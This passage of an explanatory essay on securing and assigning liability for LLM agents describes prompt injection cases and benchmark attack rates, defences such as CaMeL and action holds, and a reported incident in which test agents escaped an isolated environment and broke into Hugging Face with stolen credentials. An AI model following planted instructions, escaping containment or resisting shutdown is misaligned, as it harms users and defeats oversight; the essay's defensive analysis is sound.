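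A plain service with the same token would have used it only to manage web addresses, because its code did nothing else with it. An agent can find new uses for a permission, so an overly broad permission is more dangerous when an agent holds it.

### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its authority without making any choices. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write to its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

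The user did not have permission to change that file, and the compiler had permission only because it needed to save statistics. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the company, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Security engineers call a program with this problem a confused deputy.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for when a program could open a file kept growing, and at one point they contained fourteen logical operators. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. Users give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a user without access to the billing file has no capability for that file to give.

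The refund_this_order tool works like a capability. The agent's authority over order 1182 comes from the customer's login, and if the customer's letter also mentions order 1183, the agent can't refund that one. But it can still misuse the authority it has, for example by refunding a lamp that isn't broken.

### Prompt injection

Hardy's compiler used the wrong authority, but its task never changed. An LLM agent can also be diverted to a different task. The model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's letter and the results of its tool calls as one text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions from the rest. In a prompt injection, the agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. An attacker needs only some control over something the agent will read, such as a web page, a file or a message, and doesn't need the agent's password.

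Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe an agent in this state as a confused deputy, because it serves the attacker while staying within its permissions. They mention real cases in which files read by a coding assistant led to the theft of private keys, and calendar invitations turned assistants against their users. Several such attacks required no software flaw and used only permissions the agent legitimately had.

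The shop can't solve the problem by having the agent ignore every request in a letter, because the agent is there to deal with requests like "Please refund my lamp." But a claim in a letter that the owner has approved a larger refund should have no effect. Both come from outsiders, so to tell them apart the agent has to know what a customer is entitled to decide.

Researchers usually measure the danger with AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated sets of applications, including ones for banking and office work. In 629 test cases, the data for a task contains a planted instruction. Hempel and colleagues found that an agent running GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, carried out the planted instruction in 47.0% of cases. On a related benchmark, an agent running GPT-4o-mini followed planted instructions 52.4% of the time when an automated attacker rewrote them over several rounds.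 Rates vary widely with the model and the attack, so these results don't show the risk for the strongest current agents.

### Narrow credentials and spending limits

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that developers can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe while it relies on current kinds of models. Most designs therefore assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and limit the consequences.

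In one simple defence, the model chooses the tools it needs before it starts, and the harness then disables the others. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo's banking tasks with 576 runs per defence. With this defence, no planted instruction succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. The undefended agent had followed the planted instruction in only 4.3% of runs, so the defence blocked far more legitimate tasks than attacks, though a single bad bank transfer may matter more than many unfinished tasks.

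With a less drastic check, which examined the agent's calls instead of removing tools, the agent completed 79.7% of the tasks and three attacks got through, all of which changed a password. The check also looked for recipients in fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", while the fields in AgentDojo's email tool are named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". Permissions for agents depend on somebody getting many details like these right.

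Expiring credentials limit how long a leaked or forgotten key is dangerous. If the PocketOS token had expired after an hour, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. But some tasks last for days. If the shop's agent asks a customer for a photograph and she sends it days later, someone has to renew the agent's credentials. The harness could do this automatically while the complaint is open, but then the short expiry protects less.

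Spending limits apply to totals, so they can prevent the £160 payment above. The shop might also set a total daily limit for all complaints. If the agent normally refunds about 33 customers a day at £40 each, or £1,320, a limit of £2,000 leaves some room and caps the day's losses whatever goes wrong. But if a delivery van crashes and 80 customers report broken lamps, the agent should refund £3,200, and the limit will delay many of those refunds. A limit also applies equally to correct and incorrect refunds.

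### Who approves, and how carefully

The shop could have staff approve every refund. At one minute each, 1,000 complaints a month would take about 17 hours. Approval is only useful if people read what they approve, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may let unsafe actions through. Even attentive people find some requests hard to judge, such as a technical command shown to a user who isn't a programmer.

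Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on how people supervise agents, drawn from millions of interactions with Claude models. Some of these took place in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

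Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This fits the figures, but frequent interruptions don't show that people catch mistakes in time. People most often interrupted to provide missing context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow or doing too much. Interrupting works well when a programmer can undo the agent's last edit, but not when the agent has already sent an email.

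Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. But someone who has just approved fifty harmless requests has little reason to expect trouble from the next one.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, where approving every step takes longer. Only 0.8% of all the calls appeared irreversible, but nearly half were for software engineering, where actions are easier to undo than in most work. A Claude model made these judgements, and Anthropic can't see everything its customers' systems do.

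These figures can miss risks that come from a combination of actions, because Anthropic analysed the business customers' calls in isolation and couldn't reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences. Looking up an order is harmless, and so is sending most emails, so the leak of a customer's address might not stand out in such data. Also, 0.8% of a million calls is about 8,000 irreversible actions.

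Approval is most useful for the few actions that nobody can undo. The shop might let the agent look up orders and draft emails without approval, but require staff to approve refunds above a certain total and emails to anyone other than the customer. Staff then get fewer requests and have more reason to read each one.

### Making actions reversible

Some actions can be made reversible. An agent can edit a copy of a file instead of the original, and the shop can issue store credit, which it can cancel later. Emails and card payments are harder to reverse once sent, but the harness can hold them for a while before sending them.

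Hempel and colleagues' KAIROS system applies this idea to every action that leaves the agent's isolated computer. It releases actions that its policy clearly allows, refuses those that a rule forbids, and holds the rest. While an action is on hold, the agent continues with a copy of the changed files or a placeholder for the reply it was waiting for. Before anything becomes irreversible, another model or a person decides which held actions to release. Waiting provides more evidence for that decision, because a file that looked harmless when the agent created it may no longer look harmless once the agent has used it.

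With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, KAIROS cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection, but each set-up ran only once, so the difference is too small to mean much. A strict version that refused every doubtful action instead of holding it completed only 42.7%. Against the automated attacker, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Most of these attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the model that decided which held actions to release classified the planted instruction as authorised.

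Holding actions reduces task success more when later steps depend on their results. On a set of open-ended tasks with planted instructions, the agent completed 37.1% with KAIROS and 55.5% without it. The success rate was 90% of its usual level on tasks where the agent had to continue past one held action, and 62% where it had to continue past two or more. KAIROS has to decide immediately on requests that fetch information, because the agent needs the answer.

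If the shop held all refunds until the evening, staff would have a chance to notice forty identical payments. Customers would wait a few hours, which most would probably accept.

### Fixing the plan first

A more radical approach prevents untrusted text from influencing which actions the agent takes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has read such text, it must be impossible for the text to trigger an action that does damage. They describe six patterns that follow it to different degrees. In the shop, they might look like this:

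| Pattern | In the shop | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Requests that nobody put on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any order records or letters | Changing the plan when the records contain a surprise |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each letter and answers only "damaged" or "not damaged", and code combines the answers | Every other detail in the letters |
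| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads the letter, and another reads it but has no tools | A planner that can respond to the letter's wording |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a short program that calls the tools and the reading model | Cases the program doesn't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The model turns the letter into a database query, and the harness then deletes the letter from its context | A reply that picks up other points in the letter |

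The best-known system of this type is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. It combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, who extend it, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the trusted request, and nothing else, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
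3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the privileged model never reads it.
4. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the arguments and these records, and allows or denies the call.

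Suppose a member of staff types, "Refund the items this customer reports broken and confirm by email." The privileged model might write:

- order = look_up_order(1182)
- broken = quarantined_model("Which items are reported broken?", letter)
- refund(1182, price_of(broken, order))
- send_email(order.customer, "We have refunded the broken items.")

The letter can affect the value of "broken", but a command in it can't add another line to the program. A policy can also require that the email address come from the order record instead of the letter. The design doesn't protect the shop from false claims, though. If the customer falsely reports that both lamps are broken, the program will refund £80.

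CaMeL achieves this by moving choices from the model back into code. Once the privileged model has written its program, the order of steps is fixed, so the system runs a workflow that the model wrote for a single request. If the trusted request is only "resolve this complaint", the model has to write branches for every kind of complaint without reading this one, as the shop's programmer did when building the original workflow. The agent was useful because it could choose its next step based on what it had just read, but that ability also made it vulnerable.

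Code can also check a fixed plan before any of it runs, whereas an ordinary agent loop has no complete plan to check. CaMeL's own policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't require that a promised refund eventually follows. Nikolaou and colleagues turn the program into a model of all its possible paths, check that model against such rules, and send any violation back to the privileged model to repair the plan. Because their method simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

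### What the protection costs

On AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later researchers who ran it themselves found a much larger loss. Besides Hempel and colleagues, these include *AgentSys* (2026):

| Test and model | Harmless tasks completed, no protection | With CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no protection | With CaMeL |
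|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 38.0% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| Hempel and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B | 87.0% | 40.4% | 28.3% | 0.4% |
| Hempel and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | 29.8% | 26.5% | 32.3% | 0.0% |
| *AgentSys*, GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) found much the same, with 29 of 97 harmless tasks completed under CaMeL and no successful attacks in 629 cases.

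The low completion rates may understate how well CaMeL would do in practice. Hempel and colleagues allowed no human approval, so any call that CaMeL's policy blocked stayed blocked, though a real user could often have approved it. All three papers also present rival systems, so their researchers had less reason to tune CaMeL than its makers did. The gap narrows when attacks are present. With GPT-4.1, the undefended agent then completed only 59.8% of its tasks, compared with 40.7% under CaMeL. In all the tests, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack of this type without relying on the model to recognise one.

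Planning in advance is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because what will appear on the screen isn't known beforehand. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write fallbacks for events such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary agents. An attacker could still disguise part of a web page so that the program followed a harmful branch of its own plan. For example, the program might try to close a fake cookie notice that was really a link.

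If the shop already separates routine complaints from unusual ones, it can protect the routine ones with fixed plans. Holds, spending limits and staff approval are more practical for the rest.

### When the user agrees and the website doesn't

So far, the tools have belonged to the agent's principal. But a personal agent that shops for someone uses other companies' websites, and a website's owner may object even when the user has agreed.

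This conflict reached the courts in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of the AI browser Comet. Comet's assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and start purchases. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, Amazon alleged that the assistant entered its computers without authorisation and posed as a human user. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising. In March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon, relying on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case that held a website could withdraw access its users had granted. The court barred Perplexity from letting the assistant perform tasks on Amazon for users.

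The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. The federal law against computer hacking applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court found, on the facts before it, that the user accesses Amazon and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges also worried Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals. They kept the ruling narrow and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

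Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, Law360 reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, from its store for breaching the conditions of use, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

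Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, sees a problem if any website can use its terms to forbid a way of browsing, because people may break contracts without knowing it. But he also notes that Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and that website owners need some power to refuse access to fend off hostile programs. The appeals court decided who counts as accessing a website under the hacking law, but not whether a customer's permission overrides the store's.

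The companies also disagree about passwords. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says it keeps those details in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Even if Meta is right, an agent that logs in as the customer can do anything the customer's account allows, and the store can't easily tell whether the customer or the agent placed an order.

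### Credentials for agents

OAuth, a web standard that many "sign in with" buttons use, lets someone authorize an application without sharing a password. The application gets a token that is valid only for certain actions and for a limited time. The customer could give her agent a token to spend up to £50 at the lamp shop this week, without letting it see her saved addresses or past orders.

In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published a white paper on how far this approach works for agents. It concluded that existing standards can handle simple cases, such as an agent that uses one company's tools while the user is present, but are less well suited to agents that work unattended or across several companies. The paper recommends that agents stop impersonating users and instead carry tokens that identify both the user and the agent. The shop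 could then see that a customer's agent was placing the order, record which agent it was, and refuse orders from agents.

Delegation needs a rule, like the one for budgets in Ye and Tan's contracts, that an agent can't give another agent more authority than it has itself. The last agent in a chain can then do only what everyone before it was allowed to do. For this to work across companies, the companies have to issue and check tokens in compatible ways.

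NIST, the United States standards agency, started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, authorise them, record what they do and limit the damage from prompt injection. It proposed building on existing identity standards such as OAuth instead of inventing new ones for agents.

Better credentials would have helped in several of the cases above. The agent couldn't have deleted the PocketOS database with a token limited to managing web addresses, and Amazon could identify an agent that presented its own credentials. But a token can only show that the customer let her agent spend £50 at the lamp shop. If the agent buys a green lamp for £45 when she wanted a blue one, the purchase will still pass every check.

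## Who answers for what an agent does?

When an agent buys a £45 green lamp for a customer who wanted a blue one, someone has to pay for the mistake. With a plain service, the contract usually settles who is responsible. The payments company that runs the refund service is at fault if the service pays out £80 when the shop's code asked for £40, but the shop is at fault if its code asked for £80 by mistake.

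When an agent issues a refund, no programmer has chosen the amount, and the model's choice may have depended on what several companies supplied. One trained the model, another built the harness, a third runs the refund tool, and the shop wrote the instructions.

### Following the extra £40

Suppose the shop's agent refunds £80 when only one lamp was broken. In English law, someone who pays money by mistake can usually claim it back, so the shop would start by asking the customer. If she can't or won't repay it, the shop has to find out why the agent overpaid:

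| Why the agent paid £80 | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The instructions said "be generous" and set no limit | The shop, which deployed the agent |
| An employee typed "refund the lamps" instead of "refund the broken lamp" | The user, though outsiders can generally hold the shop to what its staff do |
| The harness had a limit, but a bug disabled it | The company that built the harness |
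| The refund tool reported a failure after paying, so the agent tried again | The tool provider, unless its agreement warned that this could happen |
| The model read "one of the two" as "both" | Unclear |

Responsibility is hardest to assign in the last case. The model's developer knows that its models sometimes misread letters, but it never saw this letter and may not have known that the model would control refunds. The harness passed on a valid request. The shop chose to let a model make the decision, but could not inspect how the model would make it.

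*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split at HubSpot, whose Breeze platform lets businesses build agents from templates. The index calls the finished agent "a joint product of the platform and the business user". HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers can't examine the underlying OpenAI model. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats such cases as examples of the "many hands problem", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

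A customer who loses out has a simpler claim. If the agent wrongly refuses to pay her the £40 she is owed for a lamp, she can rely on her rights against the shop that sold it, whatever software handled the complaint. The shop can then try to recover the money from its suppliers, but their standard terms often limit what they owe. Having more companies involved makes it harder to divide the loss among them, but this need not complicate the customer's claim.

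### What the law already covers

American contract law dealt with part of this problem in 1999. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. The definition covers the refund service, the nightly invoice job and an LLM agent.

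Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. So if a customer's agent orders a green lamp from a shop's website, the customer has probably agreed to buy it. The official commentary calls such a program a tool and holds the person who uses it generally responsible for the results. It also anticipates that programs might one day act autonomously, and leaves it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

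UETA also lets people undo some mistakes. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 when ordering from an automated seller can cancel if she acts promptly and the seller's program gave her no chance to correct the error. But this rule is for errors the individual makes, and if her agent chooses the wrong colour, it is not obvious that the error counts as hers.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it appeared on an ordinary page or came from a chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket, but a page it linked to said the airline did not allow this after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't liable for what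 the chatbot had told him. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, the same reasoning would make it hard for the shop to disown an email in which its agent promised £80. But Moffatt won because he relied on wrong information when he bought his tickets, and a customer who was promised an extra £40 may have lost nothing by believing it. She would need a different argument, such as that the email settled her complaint by agreement.

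Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was also at fault. The shop therefore couldn't excuse a wrong refusal by saying that the agent had decided on its own, but the model's developer could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the refusal. AB 316 doesn't determine how to divide the loss among those responsible.

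### California's suit against OpenAI

A much larger case may test how much of its agents' behavior a developer must foresee. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

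California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He also alleges that its conduct is a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

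OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone reports that the company pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

The court has yet to decide these allegations. Both sides' public statements concern what the company did or should have done, and neither side treats the agents as responsible. Alabama took the same approach in August, when it subpoenaed OpenAI over what the state Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

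OpenAI's reply could also help California. If every major laboratory knew that agents might ignore instructions, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an incident like this one, though the state would still have to show that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. Whatever the outcome, OpenAI both developed and ran the models, so the case may offer little guidance on situations where several parties share responsibility, such as when a shop buys a model from one company and a harness from another.

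### Comparing software agents with human agents

People have delegated work to other people for centuries, and the common law has detailed rules about it. An agent in this legal sense is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, such as a lawyer or a company director. Kolt uses these rules, along with the economic theory of delegation, to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. He groups the problems under four headings:

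- **Information.** A human agent must tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know. The shop would want to know that its agent couldn't open the customer's photograph, but it is often unclear what a model "knows" and whether its reports are accurate.
- **Authority.** A human agent must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask. "Resolve this complaint" leaves just as much to interpretation.
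- **Loyalty.** A human agent must put the principal's interests first. An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but the company behind it does, and could use a customer's confidential information for marketing or to train new models.
- **Delegation.** A human agent can generally appoint a helper only if the principal agrees, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. Some AI agents create helpers as a matter of routine.

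Kolt uses agency law mainly for analysis, since the prevailing view is that a program can't legally be an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It qualifies this with the words "at present", and some scholars have argued for a different rule.

The comparison with an employee fails on how principals control their agents. A shop can offer an employee a bonus, but a model has no use for money. The shop can supervise the employee's work, but may struggle to keep up with thousands of AI agents that act faster than people can read. It can also dismiss or sue the employee. On accountability, Willison similarly writes that it makes no sense to put an AI agent on a performance improvement plan.

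Developers could try to build agents that care about their own money or freedom, so that penalties would work on them. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might also resist being switched off. Incentives often wouldn't help anyway, because they don't correct misunderstandings, and an AI agent is more likely to misunderstand the letter than to pocket the refund as a dishonest employee would.

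Applying agency law directly could even make things worse. A principal's liability for harm caused by an agent depends partly on how much control the principal has, so a principal might escape liability by giving the software more freedom. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt cites, adds that principals aren't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, which cause the most difficult cases. A rule like AB 316 avoids this result by ruling out autonomy as an excuse.

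Writers disagree about how much of agency law to apply to AI agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) opposes applying the law directly, and uses it instead to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests using its principles when training models, without giving the models legal personhood. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, describes a proposal to amend the law to recognise programs as agents. The review also notes that all these approaches come from the common law and leave out other traditions such as civil law.

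The proposal to recognise programs as agents would also need a rule about who pays compensation. A program has no money, so a court would still have to find a person or company responsible for it.

### How rules treat discretion

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, on 22 January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), organisations following the framework should assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and enable end users to act responsibly. For the shop, this could mean giving the agent only the tools it needs, naming the person who answers for refunds, capping refunds in code, and telling staff which mistakes to look out for.

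This approach deals with discretion directly, since its first step is to decide how much the agent should have. But CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide. The framework doesn't give an injured customer a new right to compensation, though a court might use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

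The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted on 13 June 2024, has no separate category for agents. It regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and gives separate duties to "providers", who develop a system or have it developed, and "deployers", who use it in their work. Uses such as hiring and credit scoring count as high-risk. A workflow and an agent that screen job applications would normally fall into the same category, even if they choose their steps differently. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but its provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system where this isn't obvious.

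The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and monitoring after release. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so companies need to check the amended timetable.

Sorting systems by intended purpose works well for services, because someone decides a service's purpose before anyone calls it. A general agent gets a new purpose with each goal. An office agent might summarise sales figures in the morning, and a manager might ask it to rank job applicants in the afternoon. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can take on a provider's duties. The manager may not know that a typed request could have this effect.

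The Act also doesn't specify who compensates an injured person. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What developers disclose

Anyone who sues over an agent's mistake, or wants to avoid one, needs to know how the developer tested it. Staufer and colleagues looked for this information on 30 widely used agents, using public sources up to the end of 2025. They checked eight items about safety, evaluation and social impact for each agent, or 240 in all, and found nothing on 135 of them. Some of their counts bear directly on responsibility:

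| What they found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, as well as its model | 4 |

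The gaps in public information were largest for agents sold to businesses, the kind a shop would probably buy. These had nothing public on 66% of the safety items, compared with 44% for chat applications. Platforms for building agents often leave safety measures to the customer, and enterprise platforms generally leave the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

A company that reports no tests may still have run some. Staufer and colleagues tested no agents themselves, and business customers may get private reports under a contract. But every company had four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier index that used different criteria, also found limited information about safety.

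These gaps affect who pays. If a model misreads a letter and the shop can't find out how often that happened in testing, the shop will struggle to show that the developer was careless. The shop then bears a loss it may have had little chance of predicting.

### A claimed limit on accountability

Sometimes nobody may have been able to predict the loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out to prove that once agents are autonomous enough, no scheme can share out responsibility properly. They model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and set four requirements for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

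1. **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
2. **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability they would have given the outcome, based on their own action and what they had observed.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches some minimum size.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only to loops of influence that include at least one person and one AI agent. Suppose one agent at the shop reads letters, a second sets refunds, an employee corrects the results, and the first agent adapts to the corrections. This loop has three members, so n = 3.

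Each agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how much of what it believes the supervisor can't infer. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the AI agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the loop's joint result with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second requirement, nobody's share can be larger than that either, so

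total of all shares ≤ n × (1 − Λ)

The shares have to add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ > 1 − 1/n. For the shop's loop, the threshold is 2/3. If Λ is 0.7, each of the three members can take at most 0.3 of the responsibility, which leaves 0.1 assigned to nobody. The contradiction follows even without the third requirement.

The argument also depends on assumptions about how agents behave. An agent's behaviour must be a mixture of a policy that people would approve and a policy of its own, and the loop must settle into a single stable result. Anyone who can affect an outcome must also be able to foresee it to some degree, and vice versa. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent.

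The limit on foresight doesn't hold in general. In the loop with Λ = 0.7, the refund is either overpaid or not, so the employee's probabilities for these two outcomes must add up to 1. But if only the loop's members can affect the refund, the limit keeps each probability at or below 0.3, and the two can add up to at most 0.6. Someone who can't predict an agent's individual choices can still know how often it overpays. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes this base rate, but the limit used in the main proof leaves it out.

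The second requirement is also stricter than ordinary ideas of responsibility. Suppose overpayments happen in one of every 100 complaints and nobody can predict which. Each of the three members then foresees an overpayment with 1% probability, so together they can take only 3% of the responsibility, however little autonomy the agents have. Under the same rule, drunk drivers would bear almost no responsibility for a crash, because most drunk journeys end without one.

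A liability rule would avoid the problem even if someone repaired the proof. The law often makes employers pay for harm their employees cause at work, even if the employer could not have predicted it. Courts can also hold each of several defendants liable for the whole loss, so their shares need not add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that a scheme can assign all the responsibility at high autonomy if it gives up the first two requirements. A rule that the shop pays for its agent's mistakes has to give up only the second, because the shop contributed to the outcome by deploying the agent.

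Such a rule may hold someone responsible who did nothing wrong. That is easier to accept when the result is a £40 refund, which a shop can treat as a cost of doing business, than when it is a criminal conviction. The theorem's point about foresight therefore matters more in debates about blame and punishment than in those about compensation.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

People who think existing law is enough can point out that it has worked well so far. UETA covered programs that make contracts decades before LLM agents existed, and the tribunal decided Moffatt's case without any new law about chatbots. Rules written only for agents would also give companies a reason to argue about whether their software counts as an agent, or to build something just outside the definition. A customer loses as much from a workflow's wrong answer as from an agent's.

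The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends product law to software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. People injured by a defective product don't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, so it wouldn't help a customer whose only loss is £40. It also requires a defect, and it may be hard to say whether a model that misreads one letter in 500 is defective.

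The need for evidence is a strong argument for new rules. To work out why an agent refused a refund, a customer may need its instructions, every tool result and the exact version of the model, but has none of these. Kolt therefore supports proposals to identify agents, monitor them while they run and log their actions. He notes that agents' actions can be easier to trace than people's, because developers can build agents to record everything they do. Staufer and colleagues conclude from the gaps in their index that voluntary reporting isn't enough and that governments may need to require it.

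New duties of this kind don't need a legal definition of an agent. A legislature could require logs, a named operator and a way to stop the software whenever a program can spend other people's money or take irreversible actions without a person approving each one. This rule would cover a risky workflow but not a harmless research assistant.

Existing law works best where a customer deals with one company, such as a shop. The shop can compensate her first and then claim against its suppliers, which know more about their own products than she does. But small shops are badly exposed if their suppliers disclose little and limit their own liability in standard terms. A right to see the developer's test results and the full log of a disputed run would help these shops more than a ruling on whether the software counts as an agent.
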